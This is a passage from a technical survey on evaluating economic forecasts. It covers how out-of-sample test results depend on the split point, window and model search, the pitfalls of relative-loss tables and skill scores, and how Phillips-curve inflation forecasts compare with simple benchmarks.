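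The Wald formula for MSE-F helps explain why late splits produce so many of the false rejections. With one extra predictor, the 5% test rejects when the squared t-statistic from the full sample exceeds the one from the initial training sample by more than 3.19 × √(1 − R/T). That threshold is 3.0 for a split at 10% and 1.0 for a split at 90%. With the split at 10%, a useless predictor therefore needs a full-sample t-statistic of at least 1.74 to pass the test. The full-sample statistic is the same for every split, so if it is too small, trying more early splits won't produce a rejection. With the split at 90%, the squared t-statistic only has to rise by 1.0 over the last tenth of the data, which can easily happen by chance. Results also differ more between late splits, because moving the split from 80% to 90% discards half of the forecasts, while moving it from 10% to 20% discards a ninth.

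If a predictor has a real and stable effect, its squared t-statistic grows roughly in proportion to the sample. If the full-sample t-statistic is about 3, the squared statistic should rise by about 8.1 after a split at 10%, well above the threshold of 3.0, but by only 0.9 after a split at 90%, just below the threshold of 1.0. In Hansen and Timmermann's simulations, the smallest p-value for a useless predictor was most likely to come from a split between 80% and 90%, while for a strong predictor it very rarely did. A result that is significant only when scoring starts late is therefore suspect, although a relationship that appeared recently would produce the same pattern.

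Hansen and Timmermann's correction takes the smallest p-value across all the splits and compares it with cut-offs simulated for a smallest p-value. They use p-values because the distribution of MSE-F changes so much with the split point that its largest value would mostly come from certain splits. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% for a true 5% test. For three or more, their table gives a cut-off of 0.1%, which looks like a misprint. In their simulations, testing every split at the 1% level rejects at least once in about 5.5% of samples, so the correct cut-off should be slightly under 1%. The correction assumes a search over every split, so it is too strict for a researcher who tried only three.

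### Stock returns and inflation, one start date at a time

They then applied the method to monthly returns on the S&P 500 stock index from 1926 to 2010. The benchmark was the average past return. The first larger model added the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on medium-grade and top-grade corporate bonds. With 1,020 months of data, the first forecast could fall anywhere from July 1934 to May 2002.

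For start dates between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the p-value was consistently below 5% to 10%. For earlier or later start dates, the results were not significant. The favorable results are largely one result repeated, because all of those evaluation samples include the forecasts for the years after the 1973 oil shock, when other studies have also found returns unusually predictable. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, above the corrected cut-off of 2.9% for significance at the 10% level.

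The dividend yield did better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1%, which passes the corrected test even at the 1% level. The p-value was about 1% for forecasts starting in the mid-1930s and lower for those starting in the late 1990s or later.

For inflation, the benchmark used two lags of monthly US consumer price inflation, and the larger model added four common factors extracted from 131 economic series. The data run from 1960 to 2007. When scoring started in 1973, MSE-F was −23, far below the value of about −9 expected from four useless predictors. It rose as the start date moved later and ended just above zero. The p-value was close to 1 for the earliest start dates and fell below 0.10 for some start dates between 1980 and 1982, after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy. A researcher who started scoring after 1979 could easily have concluded that the factors help.

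Hansen and Timmermann give the smallest p-value as 0.023 in one place and 0.018 in another. Neither is significant at 5% after correction, and only 0.018 is significant at 10%, where the cut-off for four predictors is 0.020. They also repeated the exercise without the pre-1983 data, in case the policy change had altered the relationship. The smallest p-value was then 0.035, which is not significant at 10% after correction.

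### Exchange rates and the choice of window

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff reported that a random walk predicted exchange rates at short horizons better than the economic models of the time. A random walk forecasts no change, so it has no coefficients to estimate. A model that predicts changes from interest rates or inflation nests the random walk. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the finding, and the random walk has become the standard benchmark for exchange-rate models.

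Studies of the question have used very different windows, and Rossi and Inoue (2012) list several in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*.

| Study | Window | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Meese and Rogoff (1983) | 93 months | 7.8 |
| Molodtsova and Papell (2009) | 120 months | 10 |
| Chinn (1991) | 45 quarters | 11.3 |
| Qi and Wu (2003) | 216 months | 18 |
| Gourinchas and Rey (2007) | 104 quarters | 26 |

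A researcher may try many windows and report the best, or may pick one window and miss a relationship that another would have revealed. Rossi and Inoue propose two tests to address both problems. Each computes a standard statistic, such as ENC-F for nested models, for every window length between 15% and 85% of the sample. One test uses the largest value and the other uses the average. The cut-offs account for trying many windows. For one extra predictor and a rolling window, the 5% cut-off is 5.2 for the largest value and 1.7 for the average.

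In simulated samples of 200 observations with a useless predictor, a researcher who tried only five windows and kept the best result found a false effect in 14.5% of samples with a 5% test. Trying every window from 30 to 170 raised the rate to 19.9%. The largest-value test rejected in 6.3% of samples and the average test in 5.4%.

They also simulated a predictor that works for the first 80 observations and then stops working. A single rolling window of 40 observations detected it in 90% of samples, while a window of 80 did so in 23%. The largest-value test detected it in 94% and the average test in 65%. The largest-value test therefore protects well against an unlucky choice of window. But a forecaster who acted on the test at the end of the sample would have adopted a model that no longer worked.

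Rossi and Inoue then re-examined the exchange-rate evidence, using monthly data for ten countries from 1973 to 2008. One model used the difference between home and foreign interest rates. The other used differences in inflation and in the output gap (how far output is from its trend), the variables that central banks are thought to respond to when they set interest rates. Missing data left 17 combinations of country and model. The table shows how many were significant at the 5% level.

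| Test | Interest-rate model (8 countries) | Inflation and output model (9 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Single window of 120 months | 2 | 2 |
| Largest value across windows | 6 | 7 |
| Average across windows | 1 | 3 |

The largest-value test shows predictability in 13 of 17 cases, compared with four for a single 10-year window. Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for exchange-rate predictability is stronger than earlier work suggested. The average test is much less favorable, with a negative average ENC-F in nine of those 13 cases. At many windows, then, the best weight on the economic model's forecast was zero or below. The favorable results came mostly from short windows, which is consistent with relationships that keep changing.

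These results don't overturn Meese and Rogoff's finding, because that finding is about accuracy and ENC-F tests encompassing. A forecaster would also have needed to know in advance which window to use. Trying 17 combinations is itself a search, as Rossi and Inoue point out, but their cut-offs don't correct for it.

To test equal accuracy in the finite sample, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest t-statistic across a chosen range of windows instead of the largest, so the test rejects only if the difference in accuracy is significant at every window in the range. They do this because equal accuracy can normally hold at only one window length, where signal and estimation noise balance, and a test at any other window will reject given enough forecasts. Requiring significance at every window makes it much harder to get a rejection by searching over windows.

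### Twenty-one stock-return predictors at every split

Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, tested 21 predictors of monthly US stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate, one at a time. Fifteen come from Welch and Goyal's study, and six are measures of investor sentiment, such as first-day returns on newly listed shares. For each predictor they computed the Clark–West statistic at every split from 5% to 95% of the sample and plotted the p-values.

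The results varied so much with the split date that a researcher could support or reject predictability for a given predictor just by changing the date. Several of the traditional predictors did well at many splits but not all. Five of the six sentiment measures failed at almost every split, and the exception was the share of equity in new issues of stocks and bonds. The sentiment series have only about 550 to 640 months of data, against about 1,020 for most of the others, so some of their failures may come from low statistical power.

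Kolev and Karapandza also combined the splits into one test per predictor, using either the average or the largest Clark–West statistic. These tests broadly agreed with ordinary in-sample tests. This is partly to be expected because, by the Wald formula, the full-sample statistic is part of the score at every split, so averaging across splits brings back much of the in-sample evidence. Kolev and Karapandza argue that the dispute over in-sample and out-of-sample tests mostly disappears once a researcher uses all the splits. But using all the splits doesn't settle Welch and Goyal's question of whether a relationship still holds.

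Their cut-offs come from a bootstrap because Rossi and Inoue's published cut-offs, which correct for the search, are too low when valuation ratios are used to predict stock returns. Ratios such as the dividend–price ratio move very slowly, and unexpected changes in them are strongly correlated with unexpected returns. Kolev and Karapandza simulated 1,200 months of data with a useless predictor of this kind. At the 5% level, Rossi and Inoue's average test rejected in 9.8% of samples and their largest-value test in 13.3%. Kolev and Karapandza expect the same problem with Hansen and Timmermann's cut-offs. The dividend yield's p-value of less than 0.1% leaves some room for this error, but the result is less secure than the table implies.

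### Searching over larger models

Most forecasters also try many predictors, and Clark's simulations showed how easily such a search turns up useless ones. The best-known correction is Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000. It compares the largest average gain over the benchmark among all the candidate models with the largest gains that would arise by chance. To estimate these, it resamples the series of forecast errors many times, centers the gains at zero, and records the largest each time. It is quick because it never re-estimates the models.

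That shortcut makes the test reject too rarely when every candidate nests the benchmark. Centering at zero assumes that a useless larger model forecasts as well as the benchmark on average, but estimation noise makes it forecast worse. Even the best of several useless models therefore rarely beats the benchmark by enough to pass. Hubrich and West (2009), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, measured this in 24 simulated designs with two or four larger models. At the 10% level, the reality check had a median false-rejection rate of 2.2%, and in three designs it never rejected in 1,000 samples.

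Hubrich and West propose a simple alternative, which is to compute the Clark–West t-statistic for each larger model and take the largest. If no predictor helps, each statistic is approximately normal, so the researcher compares the result with the distribution of the largest of several correlated normal draws. With two larger models, the 10% cut-off depends only on the correlation between their statistics. It is 1.28, the same as for a single model, if they are perfectly correlated, 1.49 if the correlation is 0.8, and 1.63 if it is zero. With more than two, the researcher can simulate the cut-off in seconds.

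This test had a median false-rejection rate of 7.1% in the same designs. It also detected useful models much more often than the reality check. With four larger models, a rolling window of 100 observations and 100 forecasts, it did so in 83% of samples, compared with 43% for the reality check.

Their application to US inflation shows how the correction can change a conclusion. The benchmark forecast inflation from its own past, and each of four larger models added inflation in one category: food, energy, other goods or services. For 1984 to 2004, the model with food prices had a Clark–West statistic of 1.86, which would easily pass a 10% test if it were the only model tested but falls short of the 1.92 cut-off for the best of four. In a second set of four, the model with changes in unemployment had a statistic of 1.87, below the cut-off of 1.93.

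Both were near misses, which alone are weak evidence that the predictors are useless. But the correction was also too lenient, because Hubrich and West tried six different models across the two sets of four, which had two models in common. If the six statistics were independent, the 10% cut-off would be 2.11. For 1970 to 1983, the statistic for unemployment was 3.44, above all of these cut-offs.

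Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, extended their fixed-regressor bootstrap to larger searches. On each artificial dataset, the researcher runs the comparison for every candidate model and records the best score. The resulting cut-off accounts for estimation noise, unlike the reality check's. Clark and McCracken proved that the method is valid in large samples, including for forecasts several steps ahead.

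They tested it on 127 larger models, one for each combination of seven predictors. With R = P = 80 and one useful predictor among the seven, the best MSE-F statistic was significant at the 10% level in 67% of samples. With cut-offs from resampled forecast errors, as in the reality check, it was significant in only 21%.

The bootstrap was less accurate with slow-moving predictors. Clark and McCracken modelled a second design on Welch and Goyal's data, with 16 candidates. On average, the MSE-t test at the 10% level rejected a true benchmark in 15% of samples one step ahead and 17% four steps ahead. When they removed the correlation between the shocks to returns and the shocks to the predictors, the error rate fell to about 11%. Hubrich and West's method kept close to its intended error rate one step ahead, but it rejected in 17% to 36% of samples four steps ahead in that second version of the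 design. Their method is a reasonable choice for a few models and one-step forecasts, and the bootstrap is safer for longer horizons.

### What to report

The simplest safeguard is to graph the result at every split point, as Kolev and Karapandza recommend. A graph of the relative loss should also show the score expected from useless predictors. That score falls as R grows, so a curve that slopes down towards 1 may reflect only a drop in estimation noise. Neighboring points share most of their forecasts, so a long stretch of good results may come from a single episode, as with the default spread.

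A researcher can instead fix the split before looking at any results, and preferably choose an early one if the test allows for estimation noise. But economists have used the same US data for decades. Hansen and Timmermann point out that even if each researcher tries only one split, the profession may have tried many, and earlier results may have influenced each researcher's choice. Only data that arrive after the choice avoid this problem.

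Researchers who have already tried several splits or windows can use one of the corrected tests and report how many they tried. The count should include the larger models, because running 16 predictors through three windows makes 48 comparisons. Most of the tests above correct for the search over splits or windows or the search over models, but not both. Kolev and Karapandza's bootstrap can cover both splits and predictors, and when they applied it to all 21 predictors jointly, it still rejected the hypothesis that none of them helps.

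## Published score tables: what a relative loss shows and hides

The tests and graphs in the last section need every forecast error, which readers of a published paper rarely have. They usually get a table with one relative loss for each model and horizon, where each entry is a ratio of two averages over many dates.

### Four quarters out of a hundred

Suppose a study scores 100 quarterly forecasts, four of which fall in a financial crisis. The squared errors are as follows.

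| | Benchmark | Larger model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 crisis quarters | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Each of the 96 other quarters | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Total over 100 quarters | 196 | 185.6 | 0.947 |

The published relative loss would be 0.947, an out-of-sample R-squared of 5.3%, even though the larger model forecast worse than the benchmark in 96 of the 100 quarters. The average of the 100 quarterly loss ratios is 1.088, which favors the benchmark.

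Both calculations average the same quarterly ratios, but with different weights. The ratio of averages weights each quarter by its share of the benchmark's total loss, so the four crisis quarters have a weight of 51%. The average of ratios weights all quarters equally, so those four have a weight of 4%. The ratio of averages is the better summary for someone whose losses grow with the squared error, because that person loses more from large misses in a crisis, but it is a poor guide to relative accuracy in an ordinary quarter.

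The average of ratios has a more serious flaw. If the benchmark is almost exactly right on some date, the denominator is close to zero, and that one ratio can swamp all the others. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live comparison of electricity-market forecasts, avoids this by pooling each model's errors over all days before dividing by the baseline's. From the same forecasts, Shin reports a leave-one-year-out R-squared of 0.499 when pooling all the years and 0.347 when averaging the yearly values.

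The larger model's lead in the example is also statistically uncertain. It gains 20 in the crisis and loses 9.6 elsewhere, a net gain of 10.4. If the quarters are independent, the ordinary t-statistic is 1.04. MSE-F is 5.6, far above the 5% cut-off of about 1.6 for one extra predictor and a split halfway through the data, but that cut-off assumes constant noise variance, which does not hold in a crisis.

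Randomly resampling the 100 quarters with replacement many times, and recomputing the relative loss each time, gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.04. The larger model has the higher loss in about 9% of the samples, those with fewer than two crisis quarters. If the four crisis quarters were consecutive, they were effectively one event, and the interval is too narrow.

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, recommend such intervals instead of the usual p-values because an interval also shows the size of the gain. They resample blocks of consecutive scores to preserve the dependence between neighboring quarters. One application compares a model whose coefficients drift over time with a constant-coefficient model in forecasting US output growth, inflation and interest rates. Across variables and horizons, the error of the model with drifting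 coefficients was about 1.8% lower for mean forecasts and 6.2% lower for forecasts of the whole distribution.

The distribution forecasts were 15% better one quarter ahead, and the gain shrank at longer horizons. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals. Bands that cover all horizons at once were wider still and supported a gain only up to three quarters ahead. The method relies on Diebold and Mariano's assumptions about loss differences, so it doesn't solve the problem of the variance collapsing when the larger model's extra coefficients are zero.

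### Plotting the loss difference over time

Welch and Goyal plot the running total of the benchmark's squared error minus the larger model's. The line rises when the larger model forecasts better and falls when it forecasts worse. It ends above zero if the larger model has the smaller total squared error over the whole period, and below zero if the benchmark does.

Suppose the crisis in the example came in quarters 41 to 44. The line would drift down to −4 by quarter 40, jump to 16 by quarter 44, and drift back down to 10.4 by quarter 100. The plot would show that the whole gain came from one episode.

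The same plot shows the result for other start dates. With an expanding window, the reader only has to move the zero line to the height of the curve at the new start date. The larger model's relative loss is 1.10 if scoring starts in quarter 45 and 0.91 if it starts in quarter 41.

Welch and Goyal look for a line that drifts upward over the whole sample, including the most recent decades, and not just in a short or unusual period. Few of their predictors come close to producing one. In annual data, only the share of equity in new issues of stocks and bonds had a statistically significant out-of-sample gain, with an adjusted R-squared of 2.04%. That gain depended on the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, and over the 30 years to 2005 the adjusted R-squared was −15.33%.

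The running ratio is less helpful to plot than the running difference, because early large errors dominate it and it can move in the wrong direction. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, gives an example from the first quarter of 2020. One model had a squared error of 14.7 and its benchmark 16.9, so the model forecast better. Its relative loss still rose, because that quarter's ratio, 14.7/16.9 = 0.87, was higher than the running ratio up to then.

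Siliverstovs proposes sorting the dates by the size of the loss difference, smallest first, and recomputing the ratio after adding each one. In the crisis example, the ratio is 1.10 for the 96 ordinary quarters. It falls to 1.04 with one crisis quarter, then to 0.997, 0.97 and 0.95 with two, three and four. The larger model therefore needs two crisis quarters in the sample to do about as well as the smaller one.

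### Three quarters of a pandemic

Siliverstovs applied these tools to 59 forecasts of euro-area GDP growth, from early 2006 to the third quarter of 2020. The main model estimates a common factor from GDP and five monthly indicators, such as industrial production and business surveys. It forecasts each quarter's growth just after the quarter ends, before the first official GDP figure is released. A second model, an autoregression, uses only the last two quarters of GDP growth. The benchmark is the historical average.

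| Quarters scored | Benchmark's mean squared error | Factor model, relative loss | Autoregression, relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 5.859 | 0.377 | 3.06 |
| The 56 before 2020 | 0.474 | 0.387 | 0.947 |
| Expansions only | 0.066 | 1.33 | 1.22 |

The first three quarters of 2020 make up about 92% of the benchmark's total squared error over the 59 quarters. The autoregression had just added the collapse of spring 2020 to its estimation data, and it predicted that GDP would fall by 17.8% in the third quarter. GDP rose by 12.7%. The squared error of that forecast, about 930, is 88% of the autoregression's total. Without that quarter, the autoregression's relative loss would be about 0.68 instead of 3.06.

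The factor model's score barely changed when the pandemic entered the sample, but its advantage comes entirely from recessions. In expansions, its mean squared error was a third higher than the benchmark's. Siliverstovs argues that full-period averages therefore make complicated models look too good. That is a fair warning for anyone forecasting a normal quarter, although a central bank may care most about recessions. The evidence for the model's advantage in recessions is better than the evidence in the crisis example, because the 14 recession quarters come from three separate episodes and the factor model had a clear advantage even before 2020.

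Other recent work shows the same sensitivity. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adjusts an average of several forecasts by adding part of its latest error. When the scored period includes 2020 to 2022, the adjusted forecast has a larger root mean squared error than the original, and the best size of adjustment is zero. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) plots cumulative scores relative to a competing model. One of its models ranked second for most of the period before 2020, then suddenly fell behind some of the simpler models it combines.

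### Root errors, absolute errors and noisy targets

Reporting root mean squared error instead of mean squared error makes the gain look smaller, turning a ratio of 0.95 into 0.975, but doesn't change the winner. Switching from squared to absolute error can. In the crisis example, the benchmark's absolute errors are 5 and 1, the larger model's are 4.47 and 1.05, and the benchmark wins with a ratio of mean absolute errors of 1.022. The winner changes because squared error gives a miss of 5 points 25 times the weight of a miss of 1 point, while absolute error gives it only 5 times the weight.

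Random measurement error in the outcome moves every loss ratio towards 1 because it adds the same amount, its variance, to both models' mean squared errors. In the crisis example, measurement error with a variance of 1.96 would double the benchmark's loss and cut the larger model's gain from 5.3% to 2.7%.

Volatility forecasts are an extreme case because nobody observes volatility directly. Suppose the true variance of a day's stock return is 1, and two models forecast it with mean squared errors of 0.09 and 0.06, a true relative loss of 0.67. A researcher with only daily prices might use the squared daily return as the outcome. For normally distributed returns, it is right on average but has a variance of 2, so the measured relative loss is 2.06/2.09, or 0.986, which is a gain of 1.4% instead of a third. Using the sum of 78 squared five-minute returns as the outcome reduces the noise variance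 to 0.026 and the relative loss to 0.74. Real five-minute data are noisier than this, partly because prices bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes.

Under squared error, this kind of noise changes the size of the gain but not, on average, which model wins. Some other loss functions share this property, but many, including absolute error, don't. Pollok (2022), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, forecast the daily variance of every company in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019 and found it hard to clearly beat standard benchmarks. Pollok also warns that rankings of volatility forecasts often depend on how the researcher evaluates them.

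### What the loss is divided by

A weak benchmark makes competing models look better. Before 2020, the factor model's mean squared error in Siliverstovs's data was 61% below the historical average's and 59% below the autoregression's, so the choice of benchmark made little difference. Over the full sample, the reductions are 62% and 88%. The larger gain over the autoregression comes from a single very large forecast error by the autoregression. Siliverstovs chose the historical average as the benchmark partly because its forecasts held up better during the pandemic.

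Genov and colleagues divide a model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats a past value from the same time of day or week. The naive forecast does not account for tomorrow's weather, so a model with weather data should beat it easily for wind and solar power. The grid operators' forecasts are harder to beat, and on wind and solar the best single models of the type Genov and colleagues focus on had 16% to 22% more error than those forecasts. Shin makes the same complaint about research on currency markets, where a new variable can look useful against a weak model but add little to a sensible one.

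The rows of a table can't be ranked directly when their models cover different dates, because their scores then have different denominators. Welch and Goyal start forecasting 20 years after each variable's data begin, so their full-sample column mixes forecasts from very different periods. Stock-market variance, with data from 1885, has an adjusted out-of-sample R-squared of −27.14%, and the investment–capital ratio, with data from 1947, has −1.77%. But the variance forecasts covered 1930 to 1933, when they failed badly, and the investment–capital forecasts began only in 1967. When Welch and Goyal start the variance forecasts in 1965, the score is −2.44%, close to that of the investment–capital ratio.

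The denominator of an R-squared may also depend on an average that no forecaster could have known. Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, forecasts 93 quarterly series, mostly investment measures for US companies. Separate models for groups of similar series raise the R-squared from 0.630 to 0.677, a gain of 0.047. The denominator in both figures measures the outcomes' variation around their own average in each test year. Using the average from the training data, which a forecaster would have had, Roshka reports a gain of 0.067.

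The direction of that change is odd. No constant fits a set of outcomes better than their own average, so switching to the training average can only make the denominator larger or leave it the same, and the gain in R-squared should shrink. Either one of the two figures is wrong or they also differ in some other way, perhaps in how they were averaged across years.

A reader can avoid most of this problem by comparing the two models directly. The shares of variation that they fail to explain are 0.323 and 0.370. Dividing the first by the second cancels the common denominator, at least approximately, and gives a relative loss of about 0.87, so the better model's squared error is about 13% lower. The same 0.047 gain in R-squared would give a relative loss of 0.953 if R-squared had risen from 0.

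The mean absolute scaled error, which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2005, divides a model's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast in the training data, so that series with different units can be compared. But if the series was calmer in the training years than in the scored years, a model can have a scaled error above 1 and still beat the naive forecast on every scored date.

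### Averaging across series

Many tables report the arithmetic mean of relative losses over dozens of series or countries, but the ranking this gives can depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose model A has half the error of model B on one series and twice the error on another. With B as the baseline, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. With A as the baseline, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B looks 25% worse than A.

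The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, is 1 whichever model is the baseline. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks for comparing general-purpose models, uses it because the ranking of models then doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

A single ratio close to zero can sharply lower the geometric mean. If a model's relative error is 1.05 on nine series and 0.01 on the tenth, the geometric mean is 0.66, so the table would show a 34% gain for a model that did worse than the baseline on nine of the ten series. *fev-bench* reduces this effect by limiting ratios to between 0.01 and 100, but the 0.01 in this example would be unchanged.

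The problem is worse in the computer monitoring data used in *This Time is Different* (2025), where some series stay flat for long periods. A model can then have zero error on a series, which makes the geometric mean zero. A naive forecast can also be almost perfect, which makes the scaled error of every other model very large. The study adds a small constant before averaging, subtracts it afterwards, and leaves the errors of the flattest series unscaled. Economic series are rarely so flat, but a policy interest rate can stay at the same level for years.

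Another option is to report how often each model wins. *ModelRadar* (2025) reports the share of series on which one model beats another, which limits the effect of outliers. In the crisis example, the larger model wins in 4% of quarters. That figure ignores the size of the differences, so it is as one-sided as the 5.3% gain, and a reader needs both. *fev-bench* adds that including a new model in the comparison changes the average win rates of the others.

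### Scores that reward hedging

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Squared error is proper, but a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of a forecaster's score to a reference forecast's, usually isn't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, and the reference forecast is always 10%. With the ordinary squared error, the forecaster does best to say 30%. Now divide by the reference's squared error on the same day, which is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. For a forecast p, the expected ratio is

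0.3 × (1 − p)²/0.81 + 0.7 × p²/0.01,

and it is smallest at p = 0.5%. The forecaster should therefore predict almost no chance of rain, because dry days have a tiny denominator and any error on them is expensive.

The incentive to hedge weakens if the researcher adds up the errors over many days before dividing, because one day's outcome then has little effect on the denominator. Wilson (2008) therefore describes skill scores as only asymptotically proper. A researcher who chooses a model's settings by minimizing an average of daily ratios will pick settings that produce hedged forecasts. It is safer to tune on the average loss and compute the ratio afterwards.

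Pohle and colleagues allow ratios only for scores whose expected value is positive. This rules out the logarithmic score, which is minus the log of the probability density that a forecast gave to the outcome. Suppose the benchmark's average log score is 1.5 and the larger model's is 1.4, where lower is better. The ratio of the larger model's score to the benchmark's is 0.93. If the researcher records growth as 0.02 instead of 2%, every density rises by a factor of 100 and every score falls by 4.6. The scores become −3.1 and −3.2, and the ratio rises to 1.03, which favors the benchmark even though the forecasts are the same. The difference between the two scores is 0.1 in both cases, so that is the number to report.

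### A ratio of 1.00 and its value to an investor

Useless extra predictors would be expected to push the ratio above 1, so a ratio near 1 doesn't show that the predictors are useless. In the earlier Clark–West example, the predictors carried information even though the ratio was 1.02. Whether a small gain is worth having is a separate question that depends on the user.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked it out for an investor who divides money between stocks and safe bills and dislikes variance. The Sharpe ratio S is the average return on stocks above the return on bills, divided by its standard deviation. Without a forecast, the investor holds a constant share in stocks. With a forecast that explains a share R² of the variance of returns, the investor buys more when the forecast is high. The average return on the portfolio, above the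 return on bills, then rises by a proportion of

R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S²,

which is close to R²/S² when both are small. The investor's dislike of risk cancels out of the proportion, though it affects the absolute gain.

In monthly US data from 1871, the Sharpe ratio of stocks was 0.108, so S² is about 1.2%. One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to stock prices, had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43% after they ruled out implausible coefficients and forecasts. That is a relative loss of 0.9957, which a table with two decimals would print as 1.00. But 0.43% is 36% of 1.2%, so an investor who used the forecast would earn a return 36% higher than one who used the historical average. With a risk aversion of 3, a common assumption, the gain is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

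Part of the extra return is compensation for taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson therefore also calculated the annual fee that such an investor would pay for the forecasts if stocks had to make up between 0% and 150% of the portfolio. Gains of half a percentage point a year were common, before the cost of the extra trading. The formula also assumes that the investor knows the true R², while 0.43% is an estimate from very noisy returns. The calculation shows that a gain this small could be valuable, but not that an investor could have relied on it.

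Campbell and Thompson also argue that a predictor with a high monthly R-squared would be so profitable that investors should suspect a mistake. Pollok found a similar gap between statistical and financial measures, with slight improvements in variance forecasts leading to economically significant gains in a hypothetical options portfolio.

Small gains in the accuracy of inflation forecasts are not magnified in this way. In the Stata example, the relative loss of 0.982 is a much larger percentage gain than Campbell and Thompson's, but the typical error fell only from 0.960 to 0.951 percentage points. That difference would probably not change an interest-rate decision.

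### Checking a relative loss

A reader who finds the crisis example's 0.947 in a table could check it as follows.

1. Find the loss function. The same forecasts score 0.973 on root mean squared error and 1.022 on absolute error.
2. Identify the benchmark, and check that every row uses the same one on the same dates.
3. Compare the ratio with the score expected from useless predictors. With four extra coefficients, an expanding window and R = P = 100, that is about 1.028.
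4. Find out how much of the benchmark's total loss comes from its worst few dates. Here, four quarters account for 51%.
5. Look for a cumulative plot or a score without those dates, which would be 1.10.
6. Look for a confidence interval. Here it is 0.90 to 1.04 at best, and wider if the four quarters were one event.
7. Put the gain in the target's own units. The typical error falls from 1.40 to 1.36 overall. It falls from 5 to 4.47 in a crisis and rises from 1 to 1.05 in other quarters.

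## Contests over inflation and output: simple benchmarks and changing samples

The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. Economists have built many inflation forecasts on it, usually by comparing unemployment with the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. In comparisons since the 1990s, whether these forecasts were more accurate than the benchmark has depended on the choice of benchmark and the period scored.

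### The same as last year

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared Phillips-curve forecasts with the naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. They tested a textbook model, two models similar to ones James Stock and Mark Watson had proposed, and the Federal Reserve Board's forecasts. Over the 15 years or so from 1984, none was more accurate than the naive forecast. The Phillips-curve and Board forecasts were also no better than a coin toss at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

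In their survey *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) count 264 model variants in that study, which differ in inflation measure, predictors and number of lags. Their root mean squared errors ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times the naive forecast's. Squaring these ratios gives relative losses from 0.98 to 3.8, so even the best variant reduced the loss by only 2%.

The naive forecast has no coefficients to estimate and is a special case of many larger models. A common specification forecasts the difference between next year's inflation and the latest quarter's from a constant and recent quarterly changes in inflation. It equals the naive forecast if the constant is zero and the coefficients on the last three changes are −0.75, −0.5 and −0.25. An autoregression with three or more lags therefore nests the naive forecast, and so does a Phillips curve that adds unemployment to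 that autoregression.

### Two periods, opposite results

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, used the same kinds of model to forecast the US GDP price index and scored them separately over 1970–1983 and 1984–2004. They re-estimated every model each quarter on all data since 1960, so the training sample grew from about 10 years (40 quarters) at the start of the first period to about 24 years at the start of the second.

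Their benchmark was an autoregression, with the number of lags chosen anew at each date. The Phillips curves added one measure of economic activity, such as unemployment or capacity utilization (the share of industrial capacity in use). The table shows year-ahead forecasts, with relative losses given as ratios of mean squared errors and typical errors as root mean squared errors in percentage points.

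| Model | Relative loss, 1970–1983 | Relative loss, 1984–2004 | Typical error, 1970–1983 | Typical error, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (benchmark) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Same as last year | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve, unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Phillips curve, capacity utilization | 0.79 | 1.35 | 1.68 | 0.72 |

Every model's typical error fell by more than half, but the Phillips curves went from being more accurate than the autoregression to being much less accurate. At the two-year horizon, the unemployment model's relative loss rose from 0.61 to 1.78. The naive forecast succeeded only at long horizons. At the one-quarter horizon, its loss was 22% above the autoregression's even in the later period.

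Pooling all 140 quarters from 1970 to 2004 gives the unemployment model a relative loss of about 0.96, which looks like a small, steady gain and hides the reversal between the two periods. The earlier period has only 56 of those quarters but accounts for about 86% of the autoregression's total squared error, so it largely determines the pooled score.

### Why the ratio moved

Stock and Watson describe inflation as a trend plus temporary noise, with random shocks that shift the trend permanently. The standard deviation of the trend shocks fell from 0.91 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004, while that of the noise hardly changed (0.66 and 0.61). Inflation therefore became easier to forecast in absolute terms, as the expected squared error of a year-ahead forecast in this model fell from 1.99 to 0.35, mostly because the trend moved less.

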